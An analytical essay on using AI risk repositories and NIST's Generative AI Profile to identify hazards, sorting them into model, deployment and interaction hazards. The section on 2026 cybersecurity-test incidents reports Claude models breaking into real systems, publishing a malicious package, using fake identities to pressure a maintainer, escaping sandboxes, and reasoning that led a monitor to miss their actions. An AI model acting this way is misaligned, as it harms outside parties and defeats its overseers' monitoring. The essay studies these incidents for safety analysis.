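# AI risk repositories and standards-body risk lists as sources for hazard identification

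## Hazards, risks, harms and the use of lists

An AI risk list is a catalogue of ways artificial intelligence can lead to harm. Universities, companies, governments and standards bodies have published dozens of them, most since 2020. Two are common reference points. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 entries that researchers extracted from other lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much shorter document in 2024, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which most people call by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It describes twelve risks of systems that generate text, images and other content.

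A safety analyst uses such a list as a starting stock of hazards for analysing one product, so the source of each hazard matters. A flaw in a trained model carries over when a company builds the model into a new product, while a flaw in the product remains when the company swaps in a different model. An analyst who cannot tell whether an entry describes a flaw in the model or in the product may well fix the wrong one.

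### Model, system and deployment

A model is the trained network alone, the set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a larger system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, counts tools, interfaces and scaffolding as parts of the system. Scaffolding is the software that feeds a model its instructions and passes its outputs on to other programs. The paper treats the system, rather than the stand-alone model, as the thing to assess for risk.

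A deployment is the whole setting in which people use a model: the system, the data it can reach, the safeguards around it, its users and the organisation that operates it. A homework helper and a hospital's records software that use the same model are two deployments. The word can also mean the moment of release, as in the MIT team's labels "pre-deployment" and "post-deployment".

The distinction between a model and a system has practical importance for foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to many different jobs. NIST mostly uses "generative AI" to mean generative foundation models, and warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. Some documents don't separate models from systems. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines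 general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, so readers have to work out from the context which one a passage is about.

### From cause to harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definitions of standard safety engineering terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury, loss or damage. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a cause is whatever brings the hazard about. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity.

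The table shows a household accident alongside an AI example that NIST uses, in which a model writes a false summary of a patient's records.

| | Stairs in a house | AI summaries in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The tacks under the stair carpet have rusted through | The model predicts likely next words, and likely words are sometimes false |
| Hazard | The carpet is loose | The tool can put confident false statements into a summary |
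| Hazardous event | A resident catches a foot in the carpet and falls | A doctor believes a false statement and prescribes on the strength of it |
| Harm | A broken wrist | The wrong treatment injures the patient |
| Risk | How likely such an injury is, and how bad | How likely such an injury is, and how bad |

Risk can easily change while the hazard does not. The same loose carpet is still a hazard in an empty house, but it carries almost no risk there and a lot in a house with a ninety-year-old tenant. Likewise, the risk from the summary tool falls if doctors check each summary against the record, though the tool itself has not changed.

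The boundaries between neighbouring rows are less firm than they look in a table. The hazard could be the model's tendency to invent things or the false sentence once it is in the record, since both are potential sources of harm. Feakins and colleagues write that analysts must define hazards clearly and treat them consistently, yet their two examples of hazardous *events* are weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that behaves well only to hide other aims). Neither is an event. A capability is a property, which a model can have for years before anyone uses it.

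The meanings of these terms vary further outside safety engineering. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers, and describes both as possible results of risks. This reverses the order used in safety engineering, where the hazard comes first and the risk is an estimate of what might follow from it. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that three widely used collections of AI incidents also differ in how they define harm, risk, incident and error.

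### Competing definitions of risk

Many risk lists do not define "risk". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced the MIT database, reviewed documents that classify AI risks. By the 2025 revision, the review covered 65 documents, of which only eight explicitly defined risk.

Six of those eight definitions combine likelihood with severity. NIST, for example, defines risk as the "composite measure of an event's probability (or likelihood) of occurring" and the size of its consequences. Of the other two, Steimers and Schneider define risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, which covers missed sales targets as well as injuries. Hendrycks and Mazeika multiply hazard by exposure and vulnerability. On the stairs, the hazard is the loose carpet, exposure is the number of people who walk over it, and vulnerability is how badly a fall would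 hurt them. This formula is useful for separating the model from its surroundings, since exposure and vulnerability lie mostly in the surroundings.

Even definitions of risk that combine likelihood with severity can leave it unclear what the likelihood refers to. NIST uses the probability of an event, while Guide 51 uses the probability of harm. Suppose that one hospital summary in fifty contains a false statement and one in a hundred thousand leads to an injury. An analyst who treats the false summary as the event will record a probability two thousand times higher than an analyst who treats the injury as the event. Both can be right, provided each states which event they mean.

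The MIT team instead follows the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, and defines AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or using AI. This definition requires no probability or severity. That seems sensible for people compiling other authors' material, because a stricter definition would have required them to estimate both for every entry. But the definition excludes very little. Rusted tacks, a loose carpet, a fall and a broken wrist could all count as "risks" under it.

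NIST has the stricter definition of risk but doesn't apply it to its own entries. It labels each of the twelve by "outcome, object, or source" and gives no probability for any of them. Engineers would therefore call most of the risks in both lists causes, hazards or harms, and the analyst has to work out which each one is.

### What hazard identification is for

Hazard identification is the step in which analysts find and record the possible sources of harm. In Feakins and colleagues' account, safety management always begins with this step, once the analysts have settled what the system is and where people will use it. The later steps all rely on that record. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make harm less likely or less severe, as a nuclear plant does when it gives protective equipment to staff who handle a chemical the plant cannot do without. A named person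 must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A hazard log tracks what still needs attention. Nobody assigns a safeguard to a hazard missing from the log, so an omission at the start can go unnoticed in every later step.

One way to fill the log is to go through a checklist of hazards that others have already encountered or thought of. This takes little effort and draws on experience from outside the project. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, the journal article on the MIT database, suggest that organisations use the database's 24 subdomains, the finer of its two levels of subject categories, as a checklist in design reviews. A checklist can also show gaps in an existing plan. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) takes the risks that OpenAI's safety policy singles out for evaluation and maps them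 against the same 24 subdomains.

A checklist is limited to the hazards its compilers knew about and contains nothing about the particular system under study, so engineers also derive hazards from the system's structure. In a HAZOP study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant section by section and considers what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less, or none. STPA, a newer method, starts from a diagram of who controls what.

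Jackson and colleagues describe two further techniques, which trace how accidents unfold. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted outcome, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. Event tree analysis works forwards from a first mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the two. Both need somebody to supply the event they start from, and a checklist is an obvious place to look for one, which is a good part of why engineers keep checklists alongside their structural methods.

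It is unclear how well the older methods carry over to AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can name in advance the ways a system fails. A large language model works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and its failures can be hard to see in its output. For example, a false patient summary can read just as well as a true one.

In one adaptation, by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors work through aspects of an AI system under four headings: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its access and tools let it do) and the areas of life it can affect. They look for hazards that come from the system's competence as well as its incompetence. The aim is to search systematically instead of picking familiar scenarios. But the four headings are also a kind of checklist, listing system features rather than mishaps.

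### The two main lists

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository for a broad group of users, including researchers, developers, auditors and regulators. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 source documents. The fourth and current version, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced in December 2025, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Each entry comes with its source, and the team has sorted most entries using a Causal Taxonomy, which covers how and when a risk arises, and a Domain Taxonomy, which covers its subject. The total counts what each document lists rather than distinct hazards, so if ten documents each list privacy, the database gains ten entries. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap.

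NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still publishes the profile, and its use was always voluntary. A "profile" applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 to one setting or technology, here generative AI across all sectors. NIST wrote the profile for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI products, and most of it lists actions for them to take. NIST drew on public comments and an open working group. The twelve risks it lists are all ones that generative AI creates or makes worse and for which evidence already existed in 2024. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, which is now a serious restriction because AI systems have advanced so much since then.

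### Five things an analyst needs from a list

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on AI auditing, describes the MIT repository as "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", because it does not show how to measure any one risk. That description is fair, and the MIT team never set out to explain measurement. Repositories still vary in how useful they are for hazard identification, and five qualities matter most.

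1. The list should cover the field broadly. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed touch on 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20, so an analyst who relies on a single typical framework will miss a lot. They built the 24 largely from those same frameworks, though, and a yardstick made that way cannot reveal a hazard that everybody overlooked.

2. Its entries should sit at one level, whether cause, hazard or harm. In the literature Slattery and colleagues found broad causes such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" alongside much narrower items such as "Noisy Training Data". If a list contains both the cause and the harm of the same accident as separate entries, the analyst may count one problem twice, or guard against the harm and leave the cause alone.

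3. Each entry needs a clear definition. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch people. These are different hazards that call for different safeguards, and the bare word covers both.

4. Each hazard needs a stated source, in the sense of where the danger arises rather than which paper mentions it. The analyst has to know whether to look in the model, in the deployment or in some combination of the two, because that decides who can do anything about it.

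5. Two people who classify the same hazard independently should put it in the same place. Otherwise the categories reflect whoever did the sorting, and two teams with the same product can come away with different analyses. Researchers test this by giving the same items to several coders and measuring how often they agree. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run such a test with coders from outside their own team.

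## What makes a hazard belong to the model or to its deployment

A hazard can come from the model, the deployment, or the two together. A model-intrinsic hazard comes from a property of the trained model that persists when the deployment changes. A deployment hazard comes from the deployment and persists when somebody replaces the model with another of similar ability that could do the same job. An interaction hazard requires both a particular model property and a particular deployment condition, so removing either one eliminates the hazard.

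The model consists of its weights, and everything else in the product is part of the deployment. The instructions that a product adds to the start of every conversation therefore belong to the deployment, even if the company that trained the model wrote them. A customer who trains the model further on its own documents changes the weights and so, for this purpose, has a new model.

### Three tests

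The simplest test is to trace a hazard to its cause and note whether that cause arose in training or in building and running the product. But each cause has earlier causes. A model gives out a woman's phone number because training stored it, because the developer's software collected it, because she once put it on a website. If the analyst stops tracing at the weights, this hazard belongs to the model. Many accidents, however, have causes in both training and the product, and the test offers no way to weigh them. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that applies safety engineering to loss of control over AI, goes further and holds that a disaster never has a single root cause.

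The substitution test involves changing the deployment while keeping the model, then changing the model while keeping the original deployment. A hazard is model-intrinsic if only changing the model removes it, a deployment hazard if only changing the deployment removes it, and an interaction hazard if either change alone removes it.

A hazard can also remain after both changes, in which case the test is inconclusive. This is common because companies train their models in similar ways, so comparable models share many flaws. If the replacement model has the same flaw as the original, swapping them doesn't show whether the model caused the hazard.

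The remedy test classifies a hazard by who can fix it, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a fix. If any reduction in harm counted, every hazard would belong to the deployment, since the operator can always switch the product off. A stricter version counts only removing the hazard's source. The philosopher David Lewis mentions in *Finkish Dispositions* that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. Annealing changes the glass, whereas bubble wrap leaves it as fragile as it was. Retraining similarly changes the model, while an output filter, like bubble wrap, reduces harm without removing its source.

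Even the strict version of the distinction between model and deployment hazards depends on money and access as well as on the hazards themselves. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't alter the weights, but one that has downloaded the same model can, so more people are able to fix the same hazard.

Substitution is the best test for classifying a hazard because the definitions depend on whether the hazard persists when the model or the deployment is replaced. If it persists in both cases, its origin can settle the classification. The remedy is more useful for deciding who should act.

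### The five test cases

Five hazards cover most of the difficulties. Confabulation, usually called hallucination, is NIST's word for false output that a model states with confidence. Leakage of memorised personal data happens when a model reproduces personal details it stored during training. Leaking details fetched from a connected database is a different hazard, which comes from the product's access rules. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Over-reliance means users accept output without the checks it needs. Help with weapons means a model gives useful assistance to someone who wants to build a weapon, such as a biological one.

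The table gives the result of each test, with a question mark on the doubtful cells.

| Hazard | Where the cause arose | If the deployment changes | If the model changes | Who can remove the source | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Training | Persists | Persists (?) | Developer, in part | Model-intrinsic |
| Leakage of memorised personal data | Training | Persists | Those details disappear | Developer | Model-intrinsic |
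| Prompt injection | Both | Disappears if the model reads no outside text | Shrinks or grows (?) | Either, at a cost | Interaction |
| Over-reliance by users | Deployment (?) | Shrinks or grows | Persists | Operator | Deployment |
| Help with weapons | Training | Persists (?) | Persists in models of similar ability | Developer, in part (?) | Model-intrinsic |

Memorised data is the clearest case of a hazard that belongs to the model. An operator can filter phone numbers out of the output, but they stay in the weights and can appear again when another company builds on the same model without the filter. Philosophers call it masking when something stops a disposition from showing without removing it.

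Confabulation persists when either the model or the deployment is changed, because every current language model does it to some degree. We class it as a model hazard because it originates in training, though the deployment makes a large difference to how often it happens. A summary tool that has to quote the patient's record for every statement will probably invent less, but the same model will still have the tendency when used in another product.

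The tests give the most conflicting results for prompt injection, which requires both a weakness in the model and a product that exposes the model to strangers' text. An email assistant is vulnerable, but a chatbot that reads only what its own user types is not. Switching the email assistant to another current model does not remove the hazard, since all current models are vulnerable, though at quite different rates. This suggests a deployment hazard, but a model that could reliably tell its operator's instructions from text it was merely reading would remove the hazard from the same assistant. The operator can also remove the exposure, but only by stopping the assistant from reading email, which would leave it with little use.

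It is unclear whether over-reliance comes from the model or its deployment. Developers train models to write fluently, and fluent answers invite trust. But people also over-trust satellite navigation, and a more accurate model can make over-reliance worse, because users check a tool less when it is usually right. Over-reliance could be classed as an interaction hazard because it does harm only when the model makes mistakes. But every model makes some mistakes, so this is hardly a property of a particular model, and false statements are already listed under confabulation.

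The classification of weapons help is the least certain of the five. Feakins and colleagues trace the capability to pre-training data on the relevant topics, and they argue that there is too much of this data for developers to design the capability out completely. They propose further training to make the model refuse, and guardrails for whatever the training misses, so much of the remedy lies in the deployment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These disruptions stopped particular users but didn't remove the knowledge from the model.

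The hazard also requires a user who wants a weapon. Any product open to the public is likely to have such a user eventually, so this isn't much of a special condition. It would be one for a tool with ten vetted users, and "interaction" would be the better label there.

### The objection from systems safety

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, has long argued that safety belongs to whole systems. Applied to AI, her view leads to an objection to the very idea of a model-intrinsic hazard:

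1. Harm needs an environment. Software only puts out bits, and something else has to act on them before anyone gets hurt.
2. A hazard is a state of a whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment.
3. Whether a system gets into such a state depends on how its parts interact, so nobody can find out by examining the parts one at a time.
4. A trained model is one part of a system.
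5. Therefore no hazard is intrinsic to a model.

The explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket supports premise 1. It resulted from engineers reusing guidance software that had worked safely in Ariane 4.

Premise 2 follows the definition of a hazard in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). In its example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The wind and the nearby city belong to the environment because the plant's engineers cannot control them. The handbook also tells analysts to leave individual components out of the description of a hazard. For example, "brake failure" is a cause, and the hazard is that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles.

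Accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as its designers intended, but when customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered it, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this view to AI and treats safety as a property that emerges from the interaction of technology, people and institutions.

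The usual reply is that an object can have a disposition even though it shows only under certain conditions. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes fragility as apparently a real property, which glasses share with china cups, and adds that an object seems able to have a disposition whatever it actually does. An earlier version of the entry grounds a vase's fragility in its irregular atomic structure. A model's weights play the same part as that structure, because they dispose the model to make things up when it lacks the facts, and they are the same whether it is used in a hospital or in a homework helper.

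On this reply, premise 1 is true but does not support the conclusion. A glass needs a hard floor to break, but the fragility still belongs to the glass. Premise 2 depends partly on how "hazard" is defined. If a hazard is any potential source of harm, as in Guide 51, then a part can be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas would still include the same tendency in their analysis, but as a cause of a hazard.

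A weakness of the reply is that some dispositions seem to depend on surroundings. Something vulnerable stops being vulnerable when a fortress is built around it, although nothing inside it has changed. Philosophers dispute such cases. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects them, partly on the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions if nothing else existed.

For AI the dispute matters because "dangerous" seems closer to "vulnerable" than to "fragile", in that it depends partly on a model's surroundings. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent poses little danger on a computer nobody can reach, though its ability hasn't changed. The reply therefore works for narrow dispositions with a stated trigger and response, such as "invents a citation when asked for one it does not have", but not for "unsafe".

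Premise 3 mostly holds. Someone who knew everything about the anti-theft device would still not have predicted the trouble on the ferries without thinking about ferries. Similarly, a complete list of a model's flaws would not establish that a product is safe, and a deployment cannot be certified by testing the model alone. A hazard log entry for a model-intrinsic hazard should also include the conditions that trigger the hazard. Even when a hazard is intrinsic to the model, the risk still depends on the deployment.

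### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. An outside company called Irregular had built the environment.

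Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with a matching name and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

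Anthropic judged at the time that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a test. Security practitioners called for stronger operational controls. One of them, Diana Kelley, said "don't rely on intent, rely on controls" in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

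Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It added the fourth case, from January, and conceded that the July account had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual outputs that the model had received during the incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to read those outputs as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

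The origin test gives two answers here, because the misconfiguration arose in the test environment but the biased reasoning came with the model. Anthropic found no single root cause of that reasoning in training, but it found a likely contributor. It had trained Mythos 5 without a set of exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. When researchers later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more exercises of this kind, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

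Changing either the model or the deployment while keeping the other fixed shows more clearly which one a hazard belongs to. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the deployment had used a properly sealed network. To compare models, it ran several through a simulation of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that thought they were in a simulation were right, but the differences between models are still large.

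So the break-ins were an interaction hazard, which depends on each of its contributing factors. The incidents did depend on the misconfiguration, but July's reasoning was mistaken because showing that one factor was necessary doesn't rule out the other as a cause.

Another incident helps distinguish hazards that belong to the model from those that belong to its deployment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript,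 Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. The tendency persisted when the deployment changed, which indicates a model-intrinsic hazard. The change was modest, though, since both settings were cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off.

An analyst would do well to log the tendency and the break-ins separately because their remedies differ. Anthropic re-ran Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript with small edits. Without edits, the model kept acting against the real company about 69% of the time. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. For that model, a sentence in the instructions might have been enough. Mythos 5 looks harder to correct from outside. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence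 was unambiguous. The comparison is loose because the Opus 4.7 experiment varied what the model was told about permission, while the Mythos 5 experiment varied how real the systems appeared.

The model's flaw also weakened a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anyone who assumed the monitor was independent of the model would have overestimated the protection it provided.

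### What the classification changes in practice

The source of a hazard determines which tests can find it. Analysts can look for a model-intrinsic hazard before the product exists by running the model under many conditions. To find a deployment hazard such as over-reliance, they need realistic users and working conditions, but almost any comparable model will do. To find an interaction hazard, they need to test the actual model in its actual deployment. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the behaviour behind the break-ins partly because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. A clean result from testing a model by itself is weak evidence of safety, since some capabilities may appear only in deployment, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment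 for AI*.

Responsibility for fixing a hazard mostly depends on where the hazard comes from. Developers have to deal with hazards in the model's weights, and operators with those that come from the product and its users. When a hazard comes from the interaction between model and deployment, each side can wait for the other to act. Anthropic avoided this in July by approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, even though Irregular had built the environment.

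Who is to blame for a hazard is a separate question from whether it belongs to the model or its deployment. A company that knowingly puts a confabulating model in charge of prescriptions is responsible for that decision, wherever the flaw arose. A criminal investigation may also start before anyone has classified the hazard. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media for *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent's attack files a criminal complaint.

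The classification also indicates how long a finding remains valid. A model-intrinsic finding carries over to the next product built on the same model but lapses when the model changes. For example, Anthropic tested for sandbox escapes outside cybersecurity, using ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, so the problem was not confined to hacking exercises, but Mythos 5.1 never tried. A deployment finding still applies after the model changes, while an interaction finding needs retesting when either the model or the deployment changes.

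## How the MIT AI Risk Repository is compiled

The MIT team compiled its spreadsheet from existing lists and did not look for hazards in AI systems itself. An analyst who takes hazards from the repository therefore relies on the original lists and on the handful of researchers who chose among them and filled in the rows.

### Finding the documents

Slattery and colleagues registered a plan for their review in April 2024 and ran the main search on April 4. They searched the Scopus index of academic papers and seven preprint servers. Records had to be in English and combine a term for AI with "risk", "harm" or "hazard" and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". The team also followed up the references and citations of relevant papers and asked experts for suggestions. Together, these methods produced 17,288 unique records.

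Two team members screened the titles and abstracts of only some of the records, using ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject a record and moves the most promising remaining records to the front of the queue. They first compared their judgements on 23 records and agreed on 21. They then worked through the queue until they had met most of their stopping rules. One rule required 50 irrelevant records in a row, and another required that four papers they already knew to be important had all come up.

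Only three of the four papers had come up. The fourth was several thousand records further down, which the team attributes to a bug. After they switched to a different ranking model, the missing paper came up within the first two records. The check was useful, but it could only reveal missed papers that the team already knew about.

The repository team screened 7,945 records and stopped before reading the other 9,343. Stopping rules of this kind are designed to catch about 95% of the relevant papers, so the team probably missed a few. One person then read 91 documents in full to decide which ones qualified. A second person checked a tenth of those decisions and agreed with all of them, and 43 documents qualified.

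The database search supplied 21 of the first 43 documents, references and citations supplied 13, and experts supplied 9. The 31 documents that the team has added since then all came from recommendations, which authors, other experts and members of the public can submit. Keyword searching and citation tracing therefore account for 34 of today's 74 documents, and suggestions account for the other 40. Experts often know about good work that a keyword search misses, but other researchers could repeat the search and could not reproduce the suggestions. The team is also unlikely to add a list that none of its contacts have heard of.

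### Four versions

The table follows the version history that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published with its latest update.

| Version | Released | Documents added | New entries announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

The announced entries add up to about 1,870, more than the database holds. The totals in the team's two papers are safer to cite. The 2025 preprint reports 1,612 entries from 65 documents, and the March 2026 journal article reports 1,725 from 74, an increase of 113 entries rather than 200.

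Version 4 added some sources that are particularly useful for hazard identification because they are based on actual incidents. One classifies 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another draws on 135 incidents with chatbots.

Version 4, from December 2025, seems to be the latest version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed it as the latest in its index of resources in August 2026. The team used to screen suggestions about every three months and now describes a twice-yearly cycle. Version 4 can't contain anything first described in 2026, such as the biased reasoning that Anthropic found behind its models' break-ins.

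### What one entry contains

Anyone can copy the spreadsheet from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's main web page. Each row describes one risk as presented in one document. The example below comes from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source (title, authors, year, outlet) | *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues, 2022, conference paper |
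| Risk category | Information hazards |
| Risk subcategory | Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information |
| Description and evidence | The authors' own words, with a page number |
| Causal Taxonomy | One value each for entity, intent and timing |
| Domain Taxonomy | Privacy and security, subdomain 2.1 (compromise of privacy) |

The database has no column for how likely a risk is, how bad it would be, or whether it comes from the model or its deployment. In the 2025 preprint, Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that the database does not separate "instrumental" risks, such as a poorly trained AI, from "terminal" ones, in which the AI causes harm.

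### One person extracts and another codes

Five team members copied risks from the documents, and three assigned the categories. They first practised on sample documents, and they discussed difficult cases in meetings. But only one person extracted each entry, and only one other person categorised it. Both tried to follow each document's wording rather than guess at its intended meaning.

The rule lets a user open the original at the right page and check whether the entry is faithful to it. It also means that nobody corrects flaws in the sources.

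Duplicates are the most visible result. Weidinger's group published three related taxonomies between 2021 and 2023, and all three are in the database. A single document may also list the same hazard twice, because a broad category and its subcategories can each count as entries. The journal article at one point calls the 1,725 entries "distinct risks", but they are plainly not all distinct. The NIST Generative AI Profile is also a source document, so an analyst who reviews NIST's twelve risks and then the repository will find the same risks again, and shouldn't treat the repetition as independent confirmation.

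The rule also keeps vague entries in the repository. The team could not assign causes to 136 entries because the sources gave too little information, and they set aside another 87 that did not fit their definition of risk. One source, for example, listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Another entry, "damage to political and economic institutions", was too broad to code. All of these still count towards the 1,725 entries, of which 1,480 have causal codes and 1,506 have a domain.

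Errors are harder to see. Slattery and colleagues give the example of authors who hold human developers responsible for a biased model but write "the model generates…". In keeping with the rules, the coder follows the wording and records the AI as the cause, so the entry misstates where the authors thought the problem came from. This could mislead an analyst who wants to know whether a hazard belongs to the model or to its deployment.

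With a single coder, there is no second answer to compare, so nobody can tell a mistake from a borderline judgment. The team agrees that duplicating the work would reduce error. Until that happens, it makes sense to read the source page before copying an entry into a hazard log.

### What the team left out

Three of the team's exclusions matter for hazard identification.

Slattery and colleagues left out lists that cover a single sector or place, such as a catalogue of the ways AI fails in medical diagnosis. A hospital analysing its summary tool will find general entries about false output in the repository, but hazards specific to medical records are more likely to be in the excluded lists. The team suggests that people in a narrow field use that field's own lists.

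They also left out documents about only one kind of risk, which contain much of the fine detail. For example, someone who wants to know every known way to slip instructions into an email assistant needs a paper only about prompt injection, and this rule excludes such papers. The team has not been completely strict, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, is in the database.

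The remaining exclusion covers documents that discuss the sources of risk in very abstract terms, or the process of assessing risk. It is the most relevant to the difference between model and deployment hazards, because a document about sources is the most likely place for an author to explain that difference. This exclusion also has exceptions. The repository includes Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, perhaps because it is concrete enough.

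Slattery and colleagues added the last two exclusions after registering the protocol. They disclose the change and say they made it to keep only the most relevant documents. That is reasonable for people who want to compare broad classifications, but less helpful to a safety analyst, who would often prefer a deep list to a broad one.

Another gap, which no rule created, is that few of the documents come from the companies that build the most capable models. The 2025 preprint notes this and gives Google DeepMind as the main exception. These companies learn a lot about how their models fail, but they mostly publish it in reports on individual models, which are not classifications of risk.

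### Why the number of entries is not a measure of danger

The share of entries on a topic is not a reliable measure of how much the topic matters. In the 2025 version, "lack of capability or robustness" had 9% of the entries and competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, had 1%, but this does not mean that the first is nine times as important.

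Each entry records a risk that a document describes, whether or not the harm has occurred. Many of these descriptions also have a common origin. Of the 65 documents of 2025, 20 used a narrative review of earlier literature, the most common method, and 25 did not describe their method in any detail. Reviews that repeat the same early paper add entries to the database but no new evidence.

The number of documents that mention a risk is a better measure of attention than the number of entries, because entry counts depend on how finely authors divide a subject. In 2025, toxic content had more entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%), although fewer documents mentioned it (33% against 63%). Multi-agent risks had 3% of the entries, three times the share of competitive dynamics, but they came from just three documents, while 21% of documents covered competitive dynamics.

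Some of the same researchers later asked experts about severity in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 on a five-point severity scale, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The five subdomains that the experts rated most severe together contained only about 17% of the repository's entries.

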